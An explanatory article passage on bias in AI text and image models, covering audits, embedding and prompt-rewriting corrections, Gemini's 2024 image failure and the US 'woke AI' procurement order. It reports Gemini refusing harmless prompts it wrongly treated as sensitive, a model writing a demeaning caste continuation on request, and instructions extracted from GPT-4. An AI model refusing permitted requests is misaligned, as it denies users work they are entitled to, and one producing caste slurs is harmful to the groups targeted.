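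The researchers found that post-training had made smaller versions of the model more likely to treat "black" and "white" as colours in the pairing task. They think the model therefore failed to apply the caution it had learned about race. When they replaced its internal representation of the two words with one from a prompt about race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

But some of the pairings may not be about people if the model treated "black" as a colour. Many revolvers are black, and English often uses "black" for bad things. The figure was 93.6% when the prompt said that colours were meant, almost the same as without the hint, but only 38.5% with names such as DeShawn and Jake. The experiment shows that post-training can change direct and indirect answers in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that post-training made this model more prejudiced against Black people. The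 dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues are better evidence that racial bias can survive post-training.

Post-training may also suppress insults but not the matching compliments. *Redirected, Not Removed*, an audit of seven recent models by employees of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, had models choose which group fitted a description. The models refused 8.7% of the negative descriptions of castes but 1.0% of the positive ones. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. A model that won't call a low caste "polluted" but calls Brahmins, a high caste, "pure" still conveys the same ranking.

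The audit also argues that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias, but its results only partly support this. GPT-5.4 mini refused 22.9% of the prompts that asked which group should get authority or resources, and chose the stereotypical group every time it answered. When completing sentences, a less obvious test of bias, it refused far less often, and only 57.4% of its answers were stereotypical.

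Teaching models to avoid bias may have contributed to the neutral animals in AI-written stories and to some models' preference for women and Black applicants, though nobody has shown that it caused either. It may also make models less likely to recognise differences that matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) points out that a model could get full marks on many bias tests by ignoring race. Such a model might treat a deaf applicant like a hearing one and never mention an interpreter. The paper found that some methods for reducing bias, such as having a model correct its own answers, can make this problem worse.

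*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tests a possible remedy on questions about when groups should be treated differently, including some about affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Its method did best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

### Editing a model's internal representations

An image model first turns a prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers like those used to search résumés. Prompts about women and prompts about men differ in a fairly consistent direction, and the embedding for "nurse" may lean one way even though the word doesn't mention sex. The simplest correction measures this lean and subtracts it:

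e′ = e − (e · v)v

Here *e* is the embedding, *v* is the direction from "man" to "woman" with its length set to 1, and *e · v* is how far the embedding leans in that direction. The result, *e′*, leans toward neither "man" nor "woman".

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate version that handles several groups and is designed to preserve the rest of the prompt's meaning. Removing the lean can produce people who look halfway between the sexes, so the method then adds a random shift along the directions that separate the groups. The researchers compared it with other corrections on Stable Diffusion 3, using 100 occupations and 12 pictures for each.

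The team measured fairness on a scale where 1 means equal shares and 0 means only one group appears. For two groups, a score of *F* means the larger group's average share is 1 − *F*/2, which is the figure shown in the table.

| Correction | Average share of the majority sex | Image quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.574 |
| Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 85% | 0.601 |
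| Editing the embedding (FairImagen) | 72% | 0.541 |
| Writing a sex into each prompt | 63% | 0.586 |

Editing the embedding worked much better than a general instruction, but it slightly reduced image quality. Writing the sex into each prompt worked best, though Fu and colleagues treat that result as an upper limit because a person had to design the prompts.

In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from FairImagen on the same family of models. It reduced the majority's average share only from 94% to 91%. They followed Fu and colleagues' published evaluation set-up but made six pictures per prompt instead of 12, and other settings may also have differed.

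Chen and colleagues' method shifts some of the model's internal values in a few layers early in image generation. It learns which values to shift from pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's sex or race. This reduced the majority sex's average share to 70% on both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, with little loss of image quality. Another method, Fair Diffusion, reduced it to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3, but the image quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.484.

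In both studies, researchers reported that their own method had the best overall results among comparable methods. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that there is no standard test for corrections and that researchers often choose measures that hide side effects. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) also reports that its method made FLUX's pictures of jobs such as carpenter and judge more varied while keeping the jobs recognisable. These methods seem promising, but they require access to the inside of the model, which users of most commercial image generators don't have.

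### Adding words to the user's prompt

Prompt rewriting changes the user's prompt, not the image model. Suppose the dialysis firm types "a nurse at work". A program detects that the prompt describes a person but doesn't state a race or sex, so it picks one of each at random and sends the image model "a South Asian man working as a nurse". For the next request, it might send "a white woman working as a nurse". The firm may not see the added words.

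Having a program add a randomly chosen sex to each prompt can make a big difference to a small set of pictures. If nine in ten of a model's nurses are normally women, a page of 12 pictures of nurses has a 28% chance of showing only women. If the program chooses each sex half the time and the model follows the prompt, the chance falls to about 0.02%.

In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 with the aim of making its images of people reflect the world's population. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the change applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". The announcement didn't explain the technique, though some users concluded that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts. Most firefighters are men, so images of firefighters that matched the world's population would overstate the share of women in the job.

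OpenAI also reported that users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Without the underlying percentages, this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

Later versions of the technique could be heavy-handed. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that Derek Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023, which required it to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later. In January 2024, a developer asked DALL·E 3 for a child called Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewritten prompt gave the children five different ethnic backgrounds. One such picture is harmless, but the correction creates a new formula if every group of friends contains one child of each background.

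Rewriting prompts can also override what a user wants. Popular AI cites a study of 1,891 people, some of whom had to reproduce a target picture. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on this task. But the rewriting added many kinds of detail, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of words about race or sex.

Corrections cause the biggest problems in historical pictures. When Fu and colleagues specified a sex in the prompt "a middle ages blacksmith", the model generated women as well as men, whereas their embedding method still produced mostly men. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested instructions to diversify pictures of historical events. Racial diversity rose in 54.7% of cases, and historical accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases.

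### What went wrong with Gemini

Google ran into this problem in February 2024, when its chatbot Gemini drew people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the three-week-old image feature to avoid violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. It had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

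This tuning did not account for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range of people. A rule that only checks whether a prompt specifies race would treat "a Viking" the same way as "a firefighter", even though some depictions of a Viking would be historically inaccurate. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning involved post-training, prompt rewriting or both, so his account doesn't show which method failed.

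The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts, wrongly treating them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and promised extensive testing before restoring the feature.

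Gemini has since resumed generating images of people. In Balestri's 2026 audit, the prompts mentioned no race, but software classified as white nearly everyone Gemini's image model drew. Google had once wanted a much wider range of people, but the audit doesn't show whether the company dropped the correction deliberately.

### Asking the user

A system could avoid guessing by asking the user, "Who should the nurse be?" or by offering a menu of ages, sexes and skin tones. This would suit a storyboard artist who needs the same character in every frame. In 2022, one such user complained that DALL·E 2 kept changing a character's ethnicity.

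Asking users who should appear adds a step for everyone, including people who don't care. A chatbot also can't ask about every minor character in a story. And asking doesn't remove stereotypes that users prefer, as Gao, Xia and Zhong found when people chose among generated pictures.

Nobody appears to have tested such questions as a way to reduce stereotypes. Writing a sex into each prompt has worked well, which suggests that image models usually follow a clear answer. But in 2025, a user of Adobe's Firefly complained that it added unwanted ethnic mixtures to historical illustrations despite explicit instructions.

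### What the output should match

Corrections also fail because people disagree about the goal. Outputs could match the world, match what the user wants, show groups in equal shares, or favour groups that have been poorly portrayed.

If an image generator's output matches real-world statistics, anyone can check it against them, and the pictures won't mislead people about who does a job. But someone has to choose which part of the world to match. A clinic in Lagos that asks for "a doctor" has little use for American percentages. Statistics can also reflect injustice. If police arrest members of one group more often than their behaviour justifies, pictures of "a person under arrest" that match the arrest records will repeat the bias.

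The best argument for following users' intent is that they usually know better than a developer what a picture is for. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's March 2025 documentation for its image generator said that the system should respect explicit preferences. But intent offers little guidance when users haven't thought about who should appear, and following it can cause harm when they want a stereotype. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, a model complied with an instruction to write a negative continuation of "The Chamar person entered the temple and..." Chamars are a caste that was long excluded from temples.

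Showing every group in equal shares requires no demographic statistics and treats no group as the default. Fu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use this standard. But the result depends on which groups are listed. Fu and colleagues' software sorts faces into Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and white, so a perfect score requires 20% of each and leaves no share for Native Americans. The same standard would require four out of five people in pictures of Japanese rice farmers not to be Asian.

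Favouring poorly portrayed groups in generated content could offset how they are portrayed elsewhere. If most of the engineers a girl sees in films and advertisements are men, an even split in generated pictures still leaves her seeing mostly men. Showing more women could bring the total closer to even, which would fit the argument for equal participation in society. This goal does not justify favouring a group when the output decides who gets something. A hiring model that gives women extra points may deny an interview to a better-qualified man who has done nothing to deserve that.

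The right goal depends on the request. Accuracy matters most for history and questions of fact. When the user asks for something specific, the output should usually follow their wishes. A varied set of people is a reasonable default for a request like "someone walking a dog", which doesn't say who the person is. Google's stated policy was close to this, but Gemini failed because it couldn't reliably tell these kinds of request apart.

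### The US order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump issued *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers to factual questions and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

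The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI. One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. But the order defines language models as systems that produce text, so its purchasing rule doesn't directly cover image generators. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, extends the documentation requirements to image tools "where practicable".

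The guidance requires suppliers to give users a way to report violations and to provide basic documents, such as a summary of how they trained and tested a model. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. Seeing the prompts could expose hidden instructions like the one about "EQUAL probability", which would benefit even people who dislike the order.

The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order, which calls for neutrality, would make companies conform to the administration's ideology. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls the order censorship and says it won't make models more accurate. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* contrasts it with President Biden's order on AI, which stressed protection against unlawful discrimination. Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* asks whether the order is a lawful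 use of the government's purchasing power or violates the First Amendment, and treats its merits as policy as a separate question. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The order's two aims can also conflict. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as an example of DEI, but a model can be inaccurate without any such manipulation. In Bloomberg's audit, for example, Stable Diffusion produced far too few images of female judges. Correcting that would make the images more accurate, but it would also mean manipulating representation.

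The order was still in force in late 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, Will (2026) reported in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Their objections covered the term "unbiased AI principles" and the treatment of open-source models.

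The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops that term and the ban on ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This version requires "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately. But the government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time.

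The Pentagon took a firmer line in a memo of 20 October, calling compliance with the White House directives mandatory and providing model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.
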